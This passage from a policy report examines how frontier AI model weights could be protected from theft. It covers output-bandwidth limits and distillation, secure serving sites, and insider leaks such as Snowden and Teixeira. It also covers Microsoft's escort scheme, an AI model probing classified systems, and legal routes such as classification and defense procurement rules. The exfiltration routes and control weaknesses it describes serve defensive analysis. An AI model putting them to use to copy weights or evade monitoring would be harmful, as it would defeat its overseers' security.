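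Text answers fit easily through the slow link. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes, so 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 40 answers a second, or 3.6 million a day. That should be plenty for an agency's analysts. Text also compresses much better than weights do, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, so an operator can compress the answers and lower the limit further.

A popular commercial service needs a much faster link. If 100 million people each received ten such answers a day, the uncompressed text would average about 280 megabits per second. A thief who took over that much capacity could copy out the trillion weights in eight hours. Serving images and video would require even more capacity.

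*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests reducing the problem by putting the most capable model behind a very strict limit on outgoing data and having it answer short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full response for the user. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes another safeguard, which is to let a message leave only in reply to a request. A thief would then have to keep sending requests, which the operator could trace to an account. The paper notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, so such limits are workable at a commercial company, at least at some level of strictness.

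The limit that suits serving hinders training across several sites. A full set of training adjustments has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. At one byte per number, a single exchange over the 1-megabit link would take 93 days, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. Raising the limit enough to send the adjustments would also make it possible to send the weights out.

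Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit may make such training infeasible. They suggest one possible alternative for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. Each site could work alone for a day and then exchange adjustments to the model on encrypted disks. Every day, couriers would carry disks holding as much data as the model itself.

Companies have strong reasons to train models across sites, because a single location may not have enough power or space. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber to train models across them, and warn that attackers could intercept data on such links.

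A limit on outgoing data does very little against distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Ten million answers of 500 words are about 30 gigabytes and would pass through the 1-megabit link in less than three days. They would look like normal use at the gateway. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording questions and answers and having AI screen the prompts for suspicious patterns. On a classified network, the main protection is that a rival can't simply open an account. It would need a cleared user's help or login, and a way to get the answers out.

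### Moving only the serving

If a lab moved all its serving into a site like RAND's but kept training and research where they are, the copies that answer users' questions would be much safer. A flaw in the public website would no longer give attackers a path toward the weights, and the site's operators would need little access to them. Users' documents would also be better protected, which is often the reason for isolating a model. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), for example, bases its case for air-gapped AI on data sovereignty, security and privacy.

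This protection would have significant drawbacks for the lab. It would have to redesign products that search the web or work in a customer's software, or run them on a separate, less protected model. New versions would arrive more slowly, and the lab would have to buy or rent chips that it could not easily lend to researchers when demand was low. For a large public service, the limit on outgoing data would either restrict customers' use or be too loose to stop a theft.

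The original weights, the checkpoints and the lab's methods would remain in the research network. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to move away from this. RAND's study of research know-how describes a broad attack surface centered on people, and a secure serving site can do little to protect what researchers know.

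Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from the research network and, independently, a 10% chance of stealing them from the servers that answer users. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 19%. If moving the servers to a secure site cuts the second risk to 1%, the total falls only to about 11%. It falls less if the state's hackers respond by concentrating on the research network.

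The lab could improve these odds by deleting the research copies once training ends. Researchers would reasonably object, because they use the weights to test the model's safety, study how it works and build its successor. Deletion is more realistic for an old model that the lab still sells but no longer studies, and such a model is also less attractive to a thief.

A secure serving site protects weights best when they exist nowhere else. If the Pentagon fine-tuned a model on classified documents inside such a site, a spy in the developer's research network could steal the original model but not the classified version. The Pentagon would have a strong interest in keeping the classified version inside the site, and the developer would still have to protect the original.

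## How classified systems have fared against spies and insiders

The US government has kept secrets on closed networks for decades, and its public record gives some idea of how well similar rules would protect a model's weights. Insiders committed the two best-documented thefts. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had top-secret clearances and jobs maintaining classified computers, much like the administrators of a classified cloud.

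### Edward Snowden and the NSA

Snowden was a contract systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. In 2013 he flew to Hong Kong with secret files and gave many of them to journalists. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents from the agency's secure networks.

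Snowden had passed a background investigation and a polygraph, and he needed other people's credentials to reach some files. The committee found that he obtained his colleagues' credentials by deception and used his administrator's rights to search their personal drives. He began mass downloads in the summer of 2012, most of a year before he left.

The committee's account is hostile to Snowden. Its staff did not interview him, and they knew of interviews with his co-workers only through officials who had read reports of them. An essay in Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's work one-sided and "contemptuous of fact". Outsiders cannot check the figure of 1.5 million. But the dispute is mostly about Snowden's honesty and motives, and few people doubt that one administrator copied an enormous number of secret documents.

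The NSA responded with 40 measures that it called "Secure-the-Net". The Defense Department Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined the seven that auditors thought mattered most. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four of them, including a two-person rule for access and a second login step. The agency had also cut the number of systems administrators.

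Government Executive reported in 2017 that the NSA had not consistently secured its server racks or finished adding a second login step for high-level administrators. Federal Times reported that the agency had also failed to reduce the number of users with special access, and quoted the auditors' conclusion that its security program "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats". In 2018 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still had not carried out plans for multi-person access to data centers and equipment rooms, according to a news story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

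The SL5 draft relies on the same kind of two-person rule to stop an insider from copying weights. The NSA had strong reason to hurry after Snowden, but it had not finished putting the rule in place five years later. An AI lab has fewer buildings and systems to change, but the NSA's experience still casts doubt on the SL5 Task Force's goal of activating all the protections within six months. The lab would probably have to build the two-person rule into its systems from the start.

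### Jack Teixeira and the night shift

Teixeira was a junior airman who helped maintain computer networks for a Massachusetts Air National Guard intelligence wing on Cape Cod. His work required access to JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network, and that access also let him read the reports stored there.

The FBI believes Air National Guardsman Jack Teixeira began posting secrets to a group on Discord, a chat platform, in February 2022, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). At first he typed out passages, but around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents. He had reportedly taken the documents home because he feared being caught copying them at work. FBI agents arrested him that April. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

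Teixeira worked in a top-secret facility approved for open storage, the same approval that a hall full of running servers needs. On nights without an intelligence mission, only a crew of three was there, mainly to watch the heating and cooling system and answer the phones. Some tasks left one of them alone for hours in another part of the building, and nobody monitored what the crew printed.

His colleagues caught him reading or discussing intelligence he did not need for his job four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. Once he was copying something onto a sticky note. They told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it. His superiors twice ordered him to stop looking at intelligence.

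The Inspector General concluded that three people in the unit knew they had to report these incidents to security officials and deliberately did not. Unit members feared that the officials might "overreact". The Inspector General estimated that a proper report could have ended the leak several months earlier.

Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information, but investigators did not routinely share such details with a person's unit. Many people in the unit thought that anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever was on the network. The unit encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered.

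The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units.

The Inspector General pointed out that technicians need access to a system to maintain it but do not need to read the intelligence on it. Likewise, someone who replaces a server's power supply has no reason to read the model weights in its memory. Teixeira's unit relied on people to follow this separation. Hardware that kept administrators out of the chips' memory would enforce it even on unsupervised nights.

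There is no public evidence that either man was working for a foreign state when he took the files. The House Intelligence Committee says Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow, but its public summary does not accuse him of working for Russia beforehand. A foreign service that recruited someone in the same position could supply equipment and advice, and would tell the recruit not to post the files online.

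Foreign intelligence services may also know whom to approach. In the mid-2010s, according to ProPublica, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department clouds at Impact Levels 4 and 5. These levels hold unclassified data, some of which directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to have access to it. Microsoft's solution was to have an American with a security clearance, called a digital escort, enter commands for the engineer. A session worked like this:

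1. An engineer in China took on a request for technical support.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the request and met the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the federal cloud.

The control failed because many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. One of Microsoft's contractors advertised the job starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with staff in China. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said escorts would not know if a script with a harmless name was malicious.

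Microsoft said the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that an employee in the United States reviewed requests, and that automated checks looked for vulnerabilities in the code. Those safeguards may have worked. One escort told ProPublica that an attack would certainly be discovered eventually, but could not say whether it would be discovered before it did damage.

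DISA had authorized these clouds. In its 125-page security plan of February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, Microsoft wrote that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel", but did not mention that some of those personnel were foreigners working abroad, including in China. DISA accepted the plan. A former chief information officer of the department blamed the oversight on a failure to ask Microsoft "the perfect question".

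The outside assessor did not prevent the problem either. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Microsoft paid Kratos, as companies normally do under these programs, and a former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos strongly denied this. Even an honest assessor may check only whether a company follows its own plan, which is easy to do if the plan is vague.

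In 2024 a former contractor warned about the escorts in a complaint to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to the agency's management. When ProPublica asked about the program a year later, a DISA spokesperson could not find anyone who had heard of it.

Within days of the article's publication, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's clouds. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. The department also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security, according to ProPublica. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for civilian agencies.

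In September the department changed its security guide to exclude staff from adversarial countries and require escorts to understand the technology they supervised. Providers also had to log each escort, the person escorted and the commands they ran, ProPublica reported. In December Congress banned anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's clouds. The law also required the defense secretary to brief Congress by June 2026 and then annually for three years, according to ProPublica. The June 2026 update to the guide ended escorted electronic access.

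The public still does not know whether any of the engineers did anything wrong. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The episode is therefore evidence that a weak control went unnoticed for years, but not that anything was stolen.

Impact Level 6 would not have allowed this arrangement, because that level requires US citizens and a separate Secret management network. An AI developer could still end up in a similar position. If its best engineers had no clearances and a model failed on a closed network, the quickest fix might be to send instructions to a cleared operator who did not fully understand them. OpenAI's plan to use its own cleared engineers avoids this problem if it has enough of them.

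### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023, Chinese hackers got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to ProPublica.

They had one of the secret keys that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so they did not need the officials' passwords. A login token is data that a user's computer presents to show that the user has already logged in. Anyone with the signing key could forge one for somebody else's account.

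Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier. A separate flaw in its software let tokens signed with a consumer key open the mailboxes of companies and government agencies. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs and alerted Microsoft.

In a 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyberattacks, blamed the breach on Microsoft's security lapses. The board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. At a congressional hearing, a Microsoft executive accepted responsibility and promised improvements. The Trump administration later disbanded the board, so the next attack may not lead to a comparable public report.

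The hackers broke into a commercial email service on the internet, not a classified cloud. Their forged tokens should have been useless on SIPRNet, which has its own login tokens and no open connection to the internet. The theft is therefore little evidence of how well a Secret cloud keeps out hackers, but it does reflect on Microsoft, which had lost track of one of its most sensitive keys and also runs Secret and top-secret clouds.

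The case is also a warning to anyone who relies on encryption to protect model weights. If a developer lost track of a key, as Microsoft did, it might not realize that a thief could now read an old encrypted backup.

### An AI model tests classified systems

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said this came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command.

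An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

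The two accounts differ in an important way, because finding a flaw in a system is not the same as using it to break in and steal data. Warner was repeating what he said a general had told him, while the official spoke anonymously and may have wanted to calm things down. The official's account is safer to rely on because it is more specific, but even by that account, highly sensitive government systems had flaws a model could find in an afternoon.

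Neither account describes the access the testers started with. If the model was already on a classified network, the test shows what an insider or an intruder with a stolen login might do there, but it shows much less about whether someone on the internet could get onto that network.

Other models may be able to do similar work. Finley also reported on a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signers were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Still, many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training.

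Defenders can use the same models, but they then have to fix the bugs the models find. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reports that Mythos found 90 critical bugs and 141 important ones in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026. A manager described "a mad dash" to catch up. Secret clouds probably share many such flaws and receive the fixes later, so an attacker who is already inside may be able to exploit a flaw that Microsoft has fixed elsewhere.

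Hurried repairs are also risky. In November 2026 an NSA classified communications network went down, and the Director of National Intelligence linked the outage to patching PHP, a common programming language for websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network seemed to be working again by November 20.

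### What the public record leaves out

In publicly known cases, outside hackers mostly reached systems connected to the internet, while insiders took secrets from classified networks. A breach in November 2026 fits this pattern. Carter (2026), in *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems*, reported that it affected a network the CIA and ODNI use to gather openly available information, and that no classified information leaked.

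This pattern may exist because closed networks keep most hackers out and leave insiders as the easier route. It could also reflect which breaches become public. Snowden revealed his own identity, and Teixeira posted his documents where other people could see them. A spy who quietly passed the same files to a foreign government might never have come to public attention. A state that broke into a classified network from outside would also keep quiet, and in many cases so would the victim.

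The record is also biased in the other direction, toward failures, because the press reports leaks but not the years in which thousands of cleared administrators steal nothing. The government does not publish how many attacks its classified networks have stopped, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The inspectors general are more systematic than the press, but they also look where they expect trouble. The 2016 auditors chose seven of the NSA's 40 measures because they thought those carried the highest risk.

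Stealing weights also differs from leaking documents. Teixeira could leak something valuable in a single paragraph, but a thief with a tenth of a model's weights would have almost nothing that worked. Even one attempt to copy a weight file should also stand out if somebody is watching for it, unlike opening a document, which analysts do all day.

The size of a weight file may be less of an obstacle to an insider than it seems. A limit on outgoing network traffic would not stop someone who can carry a disk out. If Snowden's 1.5 million documents averaged one megabyte each, they came to 1.5 terabytes, more than a model with a trillion weights would take up at one byte per weight. The real average is not public and could be much smaller.

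The closest precedent for stolen model weights may be the NSA hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Like model weights, the tools worked for anyone who had a copy. North Korean hackers used one of them in a 2017 attack that spread to some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, or whether they came from a classified system.

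## Legal ways to extend the classified regime to a company's own weights

An AI lab could use DISA's public guide to start running its own data center by the Impact Level 6 rules, with dedicated servers, a locked room and hardware tokens. But it could not get government background investigations for its engineers or have DISA inspect the data center. The government reserves those services for companies that handle its secrets, and a lab's weights are not a government secret.

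### The contract has to come first

A company needs a facility clearance before it can keep classified information in its own building. DISA explains that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can grant one only after the company has a contract that generates a DD-254 form. On that form, the contracting office states what classified information the company will handle and which security rules apply. A new provider therefore has to win the contract and get the clearance before it can obtain its Impact Level 6 authorization. A provider whose cloud is already in a cleared building can skip the first two steps.

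DISA also expects the provider to show that the people who will manage the service, "including top-level corporate management", have clearances or can get them.

Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs contractors that hold classified information, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Its senior manager and the heads of its security and insider threat programs need personal clearances. If foreign investors have too much influence, the company must limit that influence before it can be cleared, which could complicate clearance for labs that have raised money abroad.

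Under the same rules, contractors may request clearances only for employees who need them for the work, and may not build up a pool of cleared staff. A lab therefore couldn't use one small classified contract to have the government vet all its researchers.

Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance does not make the company's commercial training cluster a classified system, and DISA has no reason to inspect a cluster that holds no defense data.

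### Could officials classify the weights?

If the government classified a lab's weights, most of the regime would apply automatically. Anyone who handled them would need a clearance, and every machine that stored them would need approval. Frontier weights could meet several of the conditions in Executive Order 13526. The order's list of subjects that officials may classify includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could plausibly describe the damage from a theft.

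The obstacle is the condition that the government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or control it. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originated. No agency has that authority over a model that a company trained with its own money and sells by subscription. Other models might come out differently:

- If an agency hired a lab to build a model, the lab would have produced the weights for the government, so officials could classify them.
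- If an office fine-tuned a commercial model on Secret documents, officials could classify that version, but not the original.
- If a Secret cloud hosts an unmodified commercial model, the department controls access to that copy only. Classifying it would achieve little while the same numbers sat on the developer's commercial servers.

A president could remove the ownership condition without Congress by rewriting the executive order. But the order mainly directs government agencies, so imposing secrecy on a company that had never agreed to it would probably require a statute, which the company could still challenge in court.

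Classification would also make it nearly impossible to sell the model to the public, since all the servers would have to be approved classified systems. It would suit a model that a lab used only for its own research, which is the main case the SL5 draft addresses. Prosecutors don't need classification to punish a theft, because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 already makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government.

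### How nuclear law treats private secrets

Congress has already passed one law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that can restrict information a company creates for itself. The Act's category of "Restricted Data" covers data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except for anything the government has removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it.

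The Energy Department used this authority in 2001 to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. Silex was still able to license the method to General Electric later. Under nuclear law, a company can also get a clearance without a defense contract. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, can clear a company whose licensed work involves classified information.

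An AI law could copy both parts, giving officials authority over private weights and offering licensed labs a route to clearances. Defining what the law covered would be harder than it is for uranium enrichment. The physics of enrichment changes slowly, but a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, so officials would have to keep removing old models from the category. A popular model also has many millions of customers, compared with a handful for an enrichment method.

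The constitutional limits of the nuclear law remain uncertain. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the government can suppress restricted information that a private citizen works out independently.

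### Copying the rules without the government

The simplest route is for a lab to copy the classified regime's rules. A lab can start without a new law or a sponsor, and it can adapt the rules to its own research. The SL5 draft, which includes private vetting tiers, is the most developed plan for this approach.

However, employment law limits how closely a private company can copy the government. Impact Level 6 admits only US citizens. Federal law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents and refugees in hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that voluntarily adopted the citizens-only rule could therefore break the law. The law also bars most private employers from using polygraph tests.

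Copying the classified regime is also expensive, and a lab that does so cannot force its competitors to follow. It might lose customers or researchers to a lab that spent less on security, which is the main argument for involving the government.

### Government help with vetting and buildings

An agency could instead sponsor parts of a lab. The SL5 Task Force prefers government vetting to private vetting, and Nevo's proposed national effort would cover staff and facilities as well as hardware. The June 2026 presidential memorandum already directs agencies to offer such help to willing companies.

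Existing rules might allow some of this. If an agency hired a lab to maintain a model for classified use, the contract could justify clearing the people and rooms involved, but probably not everyone who works on the commercial version. A broader program would probably need new authority from Congress, as well as money and investigators. Government background checks can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

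Sponsorship would also give the government more leverage over the lab. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over the company's terms of use, so a lab might reasonably hesitate to let the department decide which employees could enter its data center.

### Security as a condition of sale

Congress has gone furthest with procurement. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the section in full.

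The section names model weights, along with source code, training methods and data. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, and it lists theft among the risks to cover. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. The section comes much closer to protecting weights for their own sake than the impact levels do, because the impact levels depend on the sensitivity of the government's data.

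For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Secret clouds are national security systems, so these requirements could closely resemble those of Impact Level 6. But the word "similar" gives the department considerable discretion, and the law requires it to build on the NIST catalogue and its existing contractor programs where feasible.

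It is unclear how much of a lab the requirements would cover. The definition covers the components involved in developing and deploying a model the department acquires, which could include the developer's own copies of the weights. A narrower reading would cover only the version sold to the department. Neither reading would cover a model the lab never sold to the department. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic therefore weakens this route, because a company that is no longer a supplier has no contract that could include the requirement.

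Ferraro (2026) points out in *CMMC For AI?* that the law sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The law required only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. Ferraro, a lawyer who advises contractors, compares the framework with the department's cybersecurity certification program, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and was not final until autumn 2025. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a finished framework or an amended procurement rule.

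Section 1512 of the same act covers the department's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access among the risks the department's policy must address. A report on those threats was due by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1512 may improve security inside the department, but section 1513 is the one that could change how a developer stores its weights.

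Ferraro expects the requirements to influence the wider market and perhaps become a de facto industry standard. That could happen if labs found it cheaper to protect all copies of a model in the same way. But labs could instead set up a separate, better protected site for the Defense Department and leave security elsewhere unchanged.

### The October 2026 Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks (R) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D) have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors would also have to describe their security measures and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

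A contractor that discovered a theft of weights would have 72 hours to report it. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior after finding the problem to be material. The defense secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the regulations.

The bill covers companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the threshold seems low enough to cover the largest suppliers. It would not cover smaller developers, even if their weights were worth stealing.

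Banks and Gillibrand would require reports but make the security guidance voluntary, so a lab with weak protection could comply by describing its weaknesses accurately. The department would still learn how many people could copy a model it depended on, and a theft from a lab would be harder to hide.

The bill had not become law by early December. Congress usually passes measures of this kind as part of its annual defense bill, which it was still working on, but it was unclear whether the final text would include anything similar.

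### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI, by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

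The reported terms do not mention the theft of weights. The controls deal with what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it helps with cyberattacks or biological threats and whether it breaks into other systems. A company could have excellent controls of that kind and still store its weights insecurely.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

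The auditors could still help with weight security. The SL5 draft lets a lab's own security chief accredit its buildings, but a company with an outside auditor already reporting to its board could ask that auditor to check the buildings too. The auditor would need different skills, since someone who can test a model for dangerous knowledge may know little about alarm systems or chip firmware.

### Moving the model onto government property

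The government could also provide the data center. DISA's rules already allow a company to run a private Secret cloud on government premises, and the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) includes high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. The most ambitious version is a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would build advanced models.

A government site would solve the clearance problem and could use guards, encryption and intelligence that no company can buy. But it would require the biggest change in how labs work. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to a remote site.

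A government data center also offers less protection once the public can use the model. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights. This route therefore suits a model that stays inside the facility, like the one the SL5 draft assumes, much better than a commercial chatbot.

### Who would be shut out, and how much research would slow

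Strict vetting could exclude many of the people who build frontier models. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and suggests that many of them might never pass a background check. The estimate is based on where researchers earned their first degrees, so it includes people who have since become US citizens and could apply for a clearance. In unusual cases, the contractor rules allow a noncitizen with rare skills limited access to classified information, but never to Top Secret material.

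Nevo replies that even SL5 would not put a whole company inside a SCIF, because most of a lab's work does not require reading the full weights. The rules would apply to small groups. This addresses much of the objection about numbers, but exclusion would still be a serious loss for the individual, since the most important work may take place in those groups. A lab might also have to exclude the person who best understands a problem.

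Nevo concedes that most staff would dislike working under such isolation. Long waits for clearances would add to the delays that signed code and closed networks already cause, and foreign competitors would face none of these delays. Congress addressed this concern in section 1513, which requires the defense secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and to tailor the rules narrowly. If all defense suppliers had to follow the same rule, none could gain an advantage over the others by neglecting security. The rule would not constrain foreign rivals, but stealing the weights would save them years of research.

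### State power and secrecy

Critics of the administration's AI policy already worry about the extent of the president's control over the labs. An executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to new models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House kept the framework for reviewing those models confidential. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described this and related steps as "unprecedented and dangerous executive branch authority over frontier AI models" and called for congressional hearings.

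A classified regime for weights could increase that authority. An official who controlled access to the data center could delay clearances to pressure the company on unrelated matters. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

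The best reply is to limit the authority by law. Congress could allow officials to set rules for guarding the weights but not to decide what the model may say or who may buy it, and could give companies a right to appeal. A civilian agency could run the program and borrow the NSA's experts. Such limits would help, but the Anthropic litigation suggests they would not be decisive. Two courts ruled in opposite ways on the same designation, and the ban stayed in force while the case continued.

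Leaving weights poorly protected also concentrates power in the hands of any foreign government that steals them. This is a good argument for some government involvement, but it does not establish how much is justified.

Secrecy could also hide bad security and favoritism. In August 2026, Nolan reported critics' warning that the federal government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start while the model-review framework remained private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. The advocacy group had welcomed section 1513 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, so it evidently sees no conflict between stronger security and public rules.

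DISA's practice supports that view. It publishes its guide but keeps assessors' findings private, so anyone can criticize the rules without learning where a particular site is weak. A regime for weights could do the same, and could also publish how many labs passed and how often officials granted exceptions.

Outside experts could still test a protected model without the weight file by sending it questions. Classification would probably restrict employees more. An engineer who noticed a dangerous flaw in a classified model could face prosecution for describing it to a journalist, even if the company was ignoring the problem. Congress could protect reports to an inspector general or a cleared committee, but the public would have to rely on those officials to act.
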